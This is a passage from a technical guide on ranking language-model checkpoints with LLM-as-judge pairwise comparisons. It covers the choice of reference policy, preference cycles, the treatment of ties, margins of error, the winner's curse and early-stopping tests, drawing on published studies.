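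A prompt helps to separate two candidates only if they get different verdicts on it. If their results are independent, this happens on about 46% of prompts with the stronger reference policy and on about 5% with the weaker one. On the rest, usually both candidates win, and the developer has paid for two verdicts that don't help show which is better. A reference policy that is far too strong causes the same problem because both candidates usually lose. With a reference strength of 4, their win rates would be 2.9% and 3.6%.

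Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested how well each of 22 models would serve as the only reference policy. They had five judges compare every pair of models on 750 prompts. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best reference was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, which gave a ranking that agreed with the all-pairs ranking at a Kendall's tau of 0.957. The worst was o3, the strongest model in the set, at 0.818. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so comparisons with it on those prompts gave no information about the order of the others.

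The choice of reference policy mattered about as much as the choice of judge. When the researchers ranked the models from all pairs, the ranking's correlation with a human ranking (tau) differed by 0.18 between the best and worst judges. With the judge held fixed, tau differed by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst reference policies, depending on the judge.

"Mediocre" here means average for the models under comparison. A developer whose candidates are all strong needs a strong reference policy, and a developer comparing eight checkpoints from two runs needs one close to them in quality. OpenAI did this when it compared its InstructGPT models with one from the middle of their range.

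A short pilot can catch a bad choice of reference policy. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how often two models got different verdicts against each possible reference policy, using verdicts that distinguished clear wins from slight ones. The share ranged from 45% for o3 to 61% for o3 Mini. Estimates from ten prompts had a correlation above 0.91 with the full results when the pool had at least eight models. Their models differed more than neighbouring checkpoints do, so a pilot on checkpoints will probably be less precise, but it should still reveal a reference policy that loses almost every time.

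The production model is the natural reference policy for the developer in the running example, who is deciding whether to replace it. If every candidate beats it 95% of the time in the pilot, the developer knows to replace it but not which candidate to use. The developer can then choose by testing the candidates against a stronger reference policy or by comparing the leaders directly. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing all pairs when there are three models or fewer. Three models make three pairs, so this takes no more verdicts than comparing each model with an outside reference policy.

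### The previous checkpoint as opponent

Using the previous checkpoint as the opponent can keep the two models close in strength. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) did this while training a version of Llama 2 70B that wrote answers to new prompts, graded them itself and learned from its highest- and lowest-graded answers using DPO. The team saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and used Anthropic's Claude 2 to compare each checkpoint's answers to 253 validation prompts with those of the previous checkpoint. They used the results to decide when to stop training.

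*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a similar rule with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and specifies stopping when the win rate falls. The opponent was again the previous checkpoint for ordinary prompts, but an outside model for prompts that set a length limit. The developers averaged the two win rates.

The meaning of a falling win rate depends on the kind of opponent. Suppose the starting model has strength 0 and four checkpoints have the strengths below.

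| Checkpoint | Strength | Win rate against the previous checkpoint | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 57.4% | 71.1% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 52.5% | 73.1% |
| 4 | 0.95 | 48.8% | 72.1% |

When each checkpoint is compared with the previous one, the win rate falls at checkpoint 2 because the model is improving more slowly, not because it is getting worse. Only a win rate below 50%, which first appears at checkpoint 4, indicates a real decline. If the opponent is fixed instead, any fall in the win rate indicates a decline, even if it stays above 50%.

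Comparing each checkpoint only with the one before it can also miss a slow decline. If ten checkpoints in a row each lose 0.05 in strength, each wins 48.8% of its comparisons with the one before. On 253 prompts, that is about three wins short of an even split, well within the range of chance. But the tenth checkpoint would win only 37.8% of its comparisons with the model from before the decline. An occasional comparison with a fixed reference policy would reveal the decline.

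### When preferences form a cycle

A chain of comparisons between neighbours, or a ranking against one reference policy, relies on transitivity: if X beats Y and Y beats Z, X should beat Z. Average preferences can break this rule even when the judge is perfect. Suppose that a selection set contains equal numbers of three kinds of prompt, and that three policies always rank as follows:

| Prompts | Best answer | Second | Worst |
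|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | X | Y | Z |
| Summaries | Y | Z | X |
| Explanations | Z | X | Y |

Model X beats model Y on advice and explanations, Y beats Z on advice and summaries, and Z beats X on summaries and explanations. Each model wins two-thirds of the time against the one it beats, so the three form a cycle.

Changing the reference policy can reverse the choice between candidates. If Z is the reference policy, candidate Y has a win rate of 66.7% and candidate X has 33.3%, so the developer keeps Y. If Y is the reference policy, X has a win rate of 66.7% and Y, compared with itself, has 50%, so the developer keeps X. Collecting more verdicts wouldn't resolve this, because both sets of figures are correct. The developer has to decide which comparison matters. If Z is the production model, Y improves on it for most prompts, and X would be worse.

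Judges can also contradict themselves on a single prompt. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for this among 20 models on AlpacaEval in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4.0% of prompts when it judged three models of clearly different strength, and on 8.5% when the three models were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, was inconsistent on 21% to 23% of prompts in every case.

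Most of these inconsistencies involved ties. The researchers counted an average preference between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, and without that rule GPT-4-Turbo's inconsistency rate for the three similar models fell from 8.5% to 2.9%. Typically, a judge rates A equal to B and B equal to C, but prefers A to C. Brocai and Becker point out that this can be reasonable, because two differences that are each too small to notice may add up to a noticeable one. When they had six judges compare school texts and student essays, they found no strict cycles, but 3.6% to 29.3% of triples had inconsistencies involving ties.

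Strict cycles were also mostly rare in other recent counts. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports cycles in at most 1.7% of the triples in which every verdict stayed the same after an order swap. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) reports violations in 0.8% to 4.1% of cases. These violations were concentrated in a few documents whose summaries differed only subtly, and repairing them barely changed the ranking of systems.

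*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports less reassuring rates of cycles on long answers to questions: 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in 25% of triples. Developers can measure the rate for their own judge by having it compare all three pairs among three candidates on a few dozen prompts.

Averaging over many prompts removes much of the inconsistency. When Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge every pair twice in each order, they found no cycles among the 20 models' overall win rates. With one call per pair and a random order, they found a cycle in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

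Even without a cycle, the win rates were not exactly consistent with each other. GPT-4-Turbo beat GPT-4o 50% of the time, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it did so 72% of the time. Small discrepancies like this can reorder closely matched models when the reference policy changes. Across all 20 possible reference policies, only 20% of the models always kept the same rank. Some of that movement must be sampling noise, since a few hundred prompts can't reliably rank models that are nearly equal.

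Brocai and Becker argue that errors on close pairs do little harm, because the overall ranking depends mostly on getting the clearly unequal pairs right. This makes sense for their 200 essays, but they accept that close pairs matter more when the models are well matched, as checkpoints usually are. Still, if two candidates are almost equal, keeping the worse one makes little difference.

### What a round robin repairs

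In a round robin, the developer compares every candidate with every other and fits one strength to each. The fitted strengths are those that maximise

$$\sum_{i\ne j}W_{ij}\,\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}},$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the number of times candidate $i$ beat candidate $j$, and a tie adds half a win to each side. No candidate's score depends on a single opponent.

*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* restates the familiar result that when every pair meets equally often, the fitted strengths rank competitors in the same order as their won-lost records. A developer with a complete round robin could therefore rank candidates by their average win rates. The fit becomes useful when some pairs have met more often than others or not at all.

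Xu and colleagues found that comparing every pair of models in a round robin produced a ranking closer to human votes than comparing each model with a fixed reference policy. With an adjustment for answer length, tau was 0.821 with the fixed reference and 0.863 with the round robin, which means the round robin put four more of the 190 pairs among 20 models in the right order. They also tested a tournament that needs fewer comparisons because it mostly matches each new model with others of similar strength, and it performed almost as well. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the advantage of comparing all pairs depends on the size of the test. With about 600 prompts and DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the average single-reference ranking agreed with human votes about as well as the all-pairs ranking, but rankings that used o3 as the reference remained well behind.

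A round robin can't remove a real cycle. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, explain that $n$ competitors have $n(n-1)/2$ separate win probabilities, but the Bradley–Terry model has only $n-1$ free strengths. For eight candidates, it has to represent 28 probabilities with seven strengths. In the cycle of X, Y and Z, the best fit gives all three the same strength and predicts 50% for every pair, when the true figure is 66.7%. As *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) notes, any single ranking has to put a cycle into a linear order. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) warns that forcing cyclic preferences into the model can distort the ranking.

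The result can also depend on which other candidates are in the pool. Suppose the developer adds a fourth candidate, a neighbouring checkpoint of Z that gives the same answers. Y beats both copies two-thirds of the time, and X loses to both two-thirds of the time. Y's average win rate is now 55.6%, Z's is 50% and X's is 44.4%. Y comes first only because the pool includes a second checkpoint from Z's training run. Developers often have several checkpoints from each run, so they should look at the leader's direct results against its main rivals as well as its overall score.

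### Ties

Ties are common enough for their treatment to change the headline figure. After training, Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4 compare successive versions of their model on 256 test prompts, in both orders, and counted a disagreement between the two orders as a tie. The second version beat the first on 55.5% of prompts and lost on 11.7%, which leaves 32.8% as ties. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists three standard ways of handling ties, which are the first three rows here:

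| Treatment of ties | Win rate of the second version |
|---|---|
| Half a win to each side | 71.9% |
| Dropped | 82.6% |
| A full win to each side | 66.5% |
| Counted as losses | 55.5% |

A reader who sees "82.6%" without the rule could easily overestimate the improvement.

The rule can also change which candidate wins. Let $W$ and $L$ be the shares of wins and losses. With half credit, the win rate is

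$$W+\frac{1-W-L}{2}=\frac12+\frac{W-L}{2},$$

so the ranking depends on wins minus losses. If the developer drops ties, the win rate is $W/(W+L)$, and only the ratio of wins to losses matters. Suppose that candidate 4 wins 40% of its comparisons and loses 10%, while candidate 6 wins 64% and loses 26%. With half credit, candidate 6 leads by 69% to 65%. If ties are out, candidate 4 leads by 80% to 71%.

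Giving ties half credit is usually the better choice for selecting checkpoints. A checkpoint that barely differs from the reference policy might win three comparisons, lose one and tie the other 496. Dropping the ties would give it a win rate of 75%, based on only four prompts. With half credit its win rate is 50.2%, which reflects how little has changed.

A tie is nonetheless weak evidence that two models are equally good. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three sets of user votes from Chatbot Arena, in which 30% to 40% of results were ties. In a sample from one set, ties were 37% more likely on the prompts GPT-4.1 rated easiest and 35% more likely on those it rated most objective. The gap between the two models' ratings had little effect on how likely a tie was. Ignoring ties when updating ratings improved predictions of later results, including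 ties, by about 1% to 3%.

In those rating systems, a draw pulls a strong model's rating down toward a weak one's. But with a single reference policy and half credit for ties, an easy prompt that every candidate ties on moves all their win rates toward 50% and doesn't change their order. It still wastes verdicts and makes the lead look smaller.

Statisticians have also extended the Bradley-Terry model to give ties their own probability. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes two such models, one by Rao and Kupper and one by Davidson. In both, ties become more likely as the competitors get closer in strength, but Tang and colleagues found little sign of this pattern. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* tested Davidson's model on the results of machine-learning programs and found that it did worse than the simple rules. A developer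 choosing among a few candidates probably gains little from using these models.

The developer must also decide whether to let the judge declare a tie. The evidence is mildly against allowing ties. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo became more sensitive to answer order when it could declare one. In another test, Llama-3.1-8B was more accurate with two options than with three or five. If the judge has to pick an answer each time, swapping the order will still produce a tie whenever the judge's preference is too weak to hold in both orders.

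### Verdicts or probabilities

A language model judging two answers assigns probabilities to "A" and "B" before it writes one of them. A hard verdict keeps only the more likely option, while a soft verdict keeps the probability. Suppose the judge gives the candidate's answer a 90% chance of being better when it comes first and a 40% chance when it comes second. With hard verdicts, the candidate wins once and loses once, so the pair is a tie. But the average probability is 65%, which favours the candidate. The developer can count the comparison as a win or as 0.65 of a win.

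Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared these methods on pairs with known human preferences. For Llama-3.1-8B, averaging the judge's probabilities over both answer orders before picking a winner raised accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%. Ties already scored half a point, so breaking them at random would not have raised accuracy on average. The gain came from information in the probabilities that is lost when the judge's output in each order is reduced to a verdict.

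Averaging can also make verdicts more consistent with each other. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) added up a judge's probabilities for a win, a loss and a tie across both answer orders and took the most probable result. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, 4.4% of answer sets had inconsistent preferences under this method, compared with 15.2% when disagreements between orders counted as ties.

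Soft verdicts may help less when ranking whole models. Xu and colleagues got a tau of 0.684 from soft verdicts and 0.663 from hard ones, a difference of two model pairs out of 190. Many small errors on individual prompts cancel out in the average.

Soft verdicts also change what the win rate means. Suppose the judge gives a candidate a 55% chance of winning on 60% of prompts and a 20% chance on the rest. Its hard win rate is 60%, but its soft win rate is 41%. If 55% means that 55 out of 100 people would prefer the candidate's answer, then 41% is the better estimate of how often a random user would prefer the candidate. If the probabilities are badly calibrated, the soft figure may be no better than the hard one. The developer should use the same method for every candidate and report which one it was.

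The two differ much less when the judge reasons before its verdict. When GPT-4o wrote an explanation before choosing, the average standard deviation of its probabilities on RewardBench fell from 0.065 to 0.002, so it was almost always nearly certain. With averaged probabilities, GPT-4o was more accurate without the explanation on RewardBench (90.5% against 88.6%) but slightly less accurate without it on MT-Bench, a smaller set of comparisons with human votes. Smaller judges usually needed the explanation to compare answers well. A developer whose judge explains first can run it several times in each order and average the verdicts, but each extra run adds to the cost.

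## How many comparisons are needed, and why the winner's score is too high

In the running example, candidate 3 had a win rate of 58% on 500 prompts, with 40 ties. Before relying on a lead of a few points, the developer needs to know how much the win rate could change with another 500 prompts.

### The margin of error on a win rate

If the prompts are a random sample of what users ask, the verdicts themselves show how much the win rate would vary. Let $w$ be the win rate and $T$ the share of ties. With half credit for ties, a single verdict has variance $w(1-w)-T/4$. Ties lower the variance because they fall between a win and a loss. Averaging over $n$ independent prompts divides the variance by $n$, and its square root is the standard error:

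$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat w)=\sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)-T/4}{n}}.$$

The estimated win rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value in about 95% of samples. With 500 prompts, no ties and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is 2.24 points and the 95% margin is 4.4 points. Candidate 3 has a few ties, which reduces its margin to 4.1 points. Its true win rate probably lies between 54% and 62%, so it is probably better than the reference policy. Halving the margin requires four times as many prompts.

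The formula is too optimistic when prompts are related. Ten questions about the same document carry less information than ten unrelated questions, because a model that does well on one tends to do well on the others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, computes the standard error by treating each group of related questions as the unit of sampling. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The mistake may be common, since *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

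### Comparing two candidates on the same prompts

Suppose that candidate 1 wins 57% of its comparisons and candidate 5 wins 53%, with no ties. If each had answered its own random set of 500 prompts, the margin on the difference would be 6.2 points, and a gap of 4 points would mean little. But they answered the same prompts, so the developer can subtract one verdict from the other on each prompt and work with the differences:

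$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat w_1-\hat w_5)=\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Here $b$ is the share of prompts on which only candidate 1 beat the reference policy, and $c$ is the share on which only candidate 5 did. On the other prompts, both candidates got the same verdict.

The same 4-point gap can therefore be weak or strong evidence. If the candidates got different verdicts on 30% of prompts, candidate 1 was ahead on 85 of them and candidate 5 on 65. The margin of error is then 4.8 points, which is larger than the gap. If they got different verdicts on only 10%, the split was 35 to 15 and the margin of error is 2.7 points, so candidate 1 is very probably better.

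McNemar's exact test gives similar results without the normal approximation. If the two candidates were equally good, each prompt on which they differed would be a coin toss. The chance of at least 35 heads in 50 tosses is 0.3%, and the chance of at least 85 in 150 is about 6%. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) uses this test to decide whether further training has improved a checkpoint.

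Developers should keep the verdict on every prompt, since $b$ and $c$ can't be computed from the win rates alone. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that two models can be much more like each other than either is like the reference model. In that case, the margins of error on their separate win rates against the reference are too wide for comparing the two models with each other.

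### What 253 prompts can detect

A developer planning a comparison wants to know the smallest difference it is likely to reveal. The usual standard is an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. In Miller's formula, that takes a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors:

| Prompts | 95% margin near 50% | Detectable lead over the reference policy | Detectable gap between two candidates that differ on 30% of prompts |
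|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 points | 14.0 points | 15.3 points |
| 253 | 6.2 | 8.8 | 9.6 |
| 500 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 6.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| 2,000 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* compared each checkpoint with the previous one on a validation set of the size shown in the second row. A set that size is large enough to reliably detect an improvement when the new checkpoint wins 59% of the time, but not when it wins 53%.

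This matters for deciding when to stop training. In the earlier example of four checkpoints, the third had a true win rate of 52.5% against the second, and the fourth had a true win rate of 48.8% against the third. With 253 prompts and no ties, a developer who stops when the measured win rate drops below 50% has a 21% chance of wrongly stopping at the third checkpoint. If training continues to the fourth, the chance of noticing the decline is only 65%. A judge that errs at random makes real differences look smaller, so more prompts are needed for any of these purposes.

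Choosing a candidate takes less evidence than proving that it is better. The two candidates from the earlier example have true win rates of 62.2% and 66.8%. If their results are independent, the better one has only a 33% chance of a significant lead on 500 prompts, but a 93% chance of scoring higher. If the developer has to keep one of them anyway, picking the one with the higher score is sensible. Comparing the two directly is more reliable and takes 500 verdicts instead of the 1,000 needed to compare them through the reference policy. The better candidate would win 55% of the time and have about a 99% chance of being ahead after 500 verdicts.

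### The scale of a human comparison

An experiment on Chatbot Arena shows how many human votes it takes to distinguish similar fine-tuned models. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, predicted which reward models would train the best chat models. They used nine reward models to label training data and trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of labels with DPO. Chatbot Arena users then compared answers from the nine copies and three unmodified Llama models without knowing which model had written each answer.

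In six days, the team collected 12,190 votes, or about 2,032 for each model and 190 for each pair. With 190 votes, the win rate for a single pair has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the team pooled the results from all pairs in a Bradley-Terry model. The fitted scores had margins of error of roughly 10 points on the Arena's scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

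The best of the nine tuned models scored 1216, and the model they all started from scored 1178, a lead that corresponds to a win rate of 55.4%. There were enough votes to establish that the best model beat the starting model, but not that it beat the runner-up, which scored 1209. A seven-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 51%, and a direct test would need more than 19,000 comparisons to detect it reliably. Four of the tuned models scored slightly below the starting model, but the differences were too small to show that the training had harmed them.

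### More answers or more prompts

A developer who runs short of prompts may be tempted to have each candidate answer every prompt several times. This removes only part of the noise. Let $p$ be the candidate's chance of winning on a particular prompt, and suppose that it gives $a$ answers to each. The variance of the win rate is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(p)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{a}\right).$$

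The first term comes from the choice of prompts. Some prompts suit the candidate better than others, so its win rate depends on which ones are sampled. The second term comes from variation among the candidate's answers to the same prompt. Sampling more answers per prompt reduces the second term but not the first.

In an example from Miller, $p$ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. With one answer per prompt, the first term is then 1/12 and the second is 1/6. For 500 prompts, going from one answer each to four would cut the margin from 4.4 to 3.1 points, but more answers per prompt could never bring it below 2.5. One answer to each of 2,000 prompts, the same total number of answers, would give a margin of 2.2 points. In general, for a fixed total number of answers $na$, the second term stays the same, and the first is smallest when every answer goes to a new prompt.

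Sampling several answers per prompt is most useful when prompts are scarce and the candidates are very similar. Similar models tend to succeed on the same prompts, so most of the prompt noise cancels in the paired difference, but the answer noise remains. Wang compared two training runs that began from the same checkpoint on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. The noise from the choice of tasks was only about a sixth as large as the noise from the answers. Averaging results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference between the runs from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. All of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers, and preferences may behave differently.

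In pairwise comparison, if the reference policy has only one stored answer per prompt, extra answers from the candidates can't average out the random variation in the reference answers. Four verdicts on the same prompt also aren't four independent observations, so the developer should average them before calculating the standard error across prompts.

Lowering the sampling temperature is not a good way to reduce the noise either. Miller shows that it can turn variation between answers into variation between prompts, which the developer can't average away by sampling more answers per prompt. It may also change the score.

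### Why the highest score is too high

The highest of several win rates is too high on average, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Each candidate's win rate is an unbiased estimate on its own, but candidates with good luck are more likely to come first.

Suppose that all $K$ candidates have the same true win rate $w$ and that their errors are independent and roughly normal. The expected value of the highest is

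$$\mathbb{E}[\max_k \hat w_k]=w+\kappa_K\,\mathrm{SE},$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ standard normal draws. It is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four, 1.42 for eight and 1.77 for sixteen. Eight candidates that are exactly level with the reference policy would therefore produce an apparent best of about 53.2% on 500 prompts. With 253 prompts, the figure would be 54.5%.

The same luck makes ordinary significance tests misleading. If all eight candidates are equal to the reference policy, the chance that at least one looks significantly better is about 18%, compared with 2.5% for a single candidate. The developer can allow for this by requiring stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model evaluations, uses Holm's procedure. For eight comparisons at the 5% level, the smallest p-value must be below 5%/8, the next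 below 5%/7, and so on until one fails.

Real candidates have correlated errors because they answer the same prompts and are compared with the same stored reference answers. The shared part of the error moves every win rate up or down together, so it doesn't change the ranking. If every pair of candidates has an error correlation of $\rho$, the inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. For eight equal candidates and 500 prompts, it falls from 3.2 points to 2.3 when the correlation is 0.5, and to 1.0 when it is 0.9. The shared error still affects the winning score, but it is as likely to lower it as to raise it.

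Candidates usually differ in quality as well, so part of the winner's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the rest. Let $h^2$ be the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from true differences, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the measured scores. Leaving aside any error common to all the candidates, the winner's score is too high by an average of

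$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K.$$

If the standard deviation is 2 points for the eight candidates' true win rates and 2.24 points for the independent noise, the measured scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, and $h^2$ is 4/9. On average, the apparent best then scores 4.3 points above the group's average, of which 1.9 are real and 2.4 are luck. Choosing it is still better than choosing at random, but promising users the full 4.3 points would be a mistake.

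Even one candidate can have an inflated score if the developer reports it only when it looks good. Suppose a new model's true win rate against the reference policy is 47.8%, one standard error below 50%. It will appear to win about one time in six, and in those cases its measured win rate will average 51.2%, which is 3.4 points too high.

### How large the inflation is in practice

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much the top score was inflated on 14 benchmarks, including two that rely on judged answers, AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench. The inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and exceeded one point on seven benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, where 173 systems had attempted the 500 tasks, the two tied leaders scored 79.2%, and correcting for the inflation lowered their score by 0.9 points. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025,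 and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

Their correction needs no new verdicts. For a benchmark with 500 prompts, the developer draws 268 at random, with repeats allowed, finds the winner on that sample, and subtracts that candidate's score on all 500 prompts from its score on the sample. The average difference over thousands of draws, multiplied by $\sqrt{268/500}$ to adjust for the full number of prompts, shows how much selection inflates the winning score. Each drawn prompt keeps its verdicts for every candidate, which preserves the correlations between candidates. The samples are smaller than the full set because full-size samples make the method unreliable when candidates are nearly tied.

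To test the correction, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues chose winners on half of each benchmark and scored them on the other half. The average error in the winning score fell from 2.38 points to 0.73.

Selection can also mislead the public when a company sees many scores and publishes one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena had let some companies test several models privately and choose which to release. Meta had 27 private variants on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. Most developers did not seem to know this was possible.

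To see how much luck could affect a score, the team submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a gap of 17 is unsurprising. With 27 identical copies and independent errors of that size, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

The team's simulation is harder to interpret. A summary in the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, but the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. The simulated variants also differed in true skill, so part of the gain came from finding a better model. Several team members disclose that they had submitted competing models from Cohere. But the test with identical copies doesn't depend on their view of the site, and it shows the problem most clearly.

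A research paper can have the same problem when it reports the best checkpoint of each run. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) introduces a way to decide, during reinforcement learning, where in a solution the model should try different continuations. The experiments covered three models, two subjects and four methods, for 24 runs in total. The main results came from the checkpoint in each run with the best average on the validation benchmarks. The researchers then recalculated the results in two other ways, first by choosing the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark, and then by using the same training step for every run in a group.

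The choice of rule affected the scores more than it affected the main conclusions. Compared with using a fixed step, taking the best checkpoint for each benchmark raised the average by 1.98 points for the older methods and 1.71 for the new ones. Taking the best checkpoint also scored 0.52 points higher than the paper's rule, which implies that the paper's rule added about 1.3 points over a fixed step. Some of that increase is real, because checkpoints differ in quality. One of the new methods led in mathematics on all three models under every rule, but several leads of less than a point went to a different method when the rule changed. Picking a checkpoint for each benchmark can also produce an average that no single model achieved, because the scores may come from different checkpoints.

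### Fresh prompts for the winner

The simplest remedy is to compare the chosen candidate with the reference policy again, on the prompts set aside for the final report. Luck on the selection set doesn't carry over to new prompts, so the new win rate is unbiased. With 500 new prompts, its margin is the usual 4.4 points. The developer should report this figure even if it is disappointing. Switching to the runner-up would turn the new prompts into a second selection set.

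*PragReST* (2026) describes this kind of separation. The developers generated new questions for choosing among checkpoints, removed any that appeared in the training data, and used the same set for every checkpoint. None of the questions appeared in the benchmarks used for the final results. However, the judge was the same one that had supplied the training rewards. Using fresh prompts corrects for luck but can't reveal a bias that the judge applies to every prompt.

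Reusing the selection prompts is safer when the winner becomes the model to beat. Suppose the developer trains candidate 3 further and asks whether the new version is better. Candidate 3's score is probably inflated, so the old prompts tend to make the improvement look smaller. Chen and Li prove that their test keeps the risk of accepting a worthless update below the chosen level, provided that each result is simply right or wrong and the developer fixed the training recipe before seeing the selection results. Reuse also doubles the number of paired results, since 256 new evaluations cover 256 old prompts but only 128 fresh ones, which both models must answer. However, the test may miss a small real improvement when prompts are reused.

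### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

The calculations so far assume that the number of prompts is fixed in advance. A candidate that wins 48 of its first 50 comparisons doesn't need another 450, but with an ordinary test the developer can't validly stop whenever the result looks convincing. Checking ten times at equal intervals raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 19%.

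Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, use a test that remains valid however often the developer checks it. It works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with one dollar and stakes a fixed share of it on the candidate at even odds. After verdict $v_t$, the gambler's money is

$$E_t=E_{t-1}\left(1+\lambda\left(v_t-\tfrac12\right)\right).$$

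With $\lambda=0.4$, the stake is 20%, so a win multiplies the money by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8. A tie, counted as half a win, leaves the money unchanged. If the two models are equally good, the average multiplier is 1, so the gambler can't expect to profit, and the chance of ever reaching \$20 is at most one in 20. Reaching it is therefore strong evidence that the candidate is better, and the developer can stop. In general, a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$ requires a threshold of $1/\alpha$.

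Suppose that the candidate's true win rate is 60%. Each comparison raises the logarithm of the money by an average of

$$0.6\log 1.2+0.4\log 0.8\approx0.0201.$$

The logarithm of 20 is about 3.00, so the test takes roughly 3.00/0.0201, or 150, comparisons on average. About one test in eight would finish within 50 comparisons, and about one in fifteen would need more than 350.

The stake matters. If the true win rate is 55%, a 20% stake is too large, and the money tends to shrink even though the candidate is better. The best stake is twice the candidate's lead over 50%, which the developer doesn't know in advance. The algorithm estimates it from earlier verdicts and sets it before each new one. With the best stake, the average length compares with a fixed test as follows:

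| True win rate | Average comparisons with early stopping | Comparisons for a fixed test with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 150 | 196 |
| 55% | 600 | 785 |
| 52% | 3,740 | 4,906 |

Either model could be better, so the algorithm runs a second set of bets on the opponent. If the models are equal, either set could reach the threshold by chance, so each needs a threshold of 40 to keep the total risk at 5%.

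The algorithm also chooses the prompts. A language model reads each prompt and the earlier results, then predicts which model people will prefer. The algorithm favours prompts likely to add evidence for the model that is ahead, but gives every prompt some chance of being picked. Favouring some prompts would bias the test, so the algorithm multiplies the money by the prompt's normal frequency divided by the frequency with which the algorithm picks it. Bad predictions may slow the test but don't raise the risk of a false alarm. The benefit was modest, with the method needing fewer comparisons than random prompts in 57% to 59% of trials on three collections of preference data.

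To rank many models, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues combined the test with standard sorting algorithms, which don't need to compare every pair. They also let the risk of error vary from pair to pair, accepting more risk where a decision would take many votes or a mistake would matter little. Their quicksort version used between 6.8% and 21.8% of the available comparisons:

| Preference data | Models | Comparisons used | Agreement with preferences | Agreement of a Bradley-Terry ranking using all the data |
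|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 46 | 9.7% | 61.0% | 62.6% |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations | 19 | 21.8% | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 17 | 6.8% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

A random ranking would agree with about 50% of the preferences, so the shorter procedure lost little. Sorting and early stopping probably account for most of the saving, since choosing the prompts helped only slightly.

A developer with eight checkpoints should expect a smaller benefit. A knockout takes only seven matches, but neighbouring checkpoints may be almost equal, and a match with a true win rate of 52% needs thousands of comparisons. It makes sense to set a maximum number of comparisons per match in advance and treat any pair that reaches it as equally good. The financial savings from early stopping also depend on whether the models have already written their answers.

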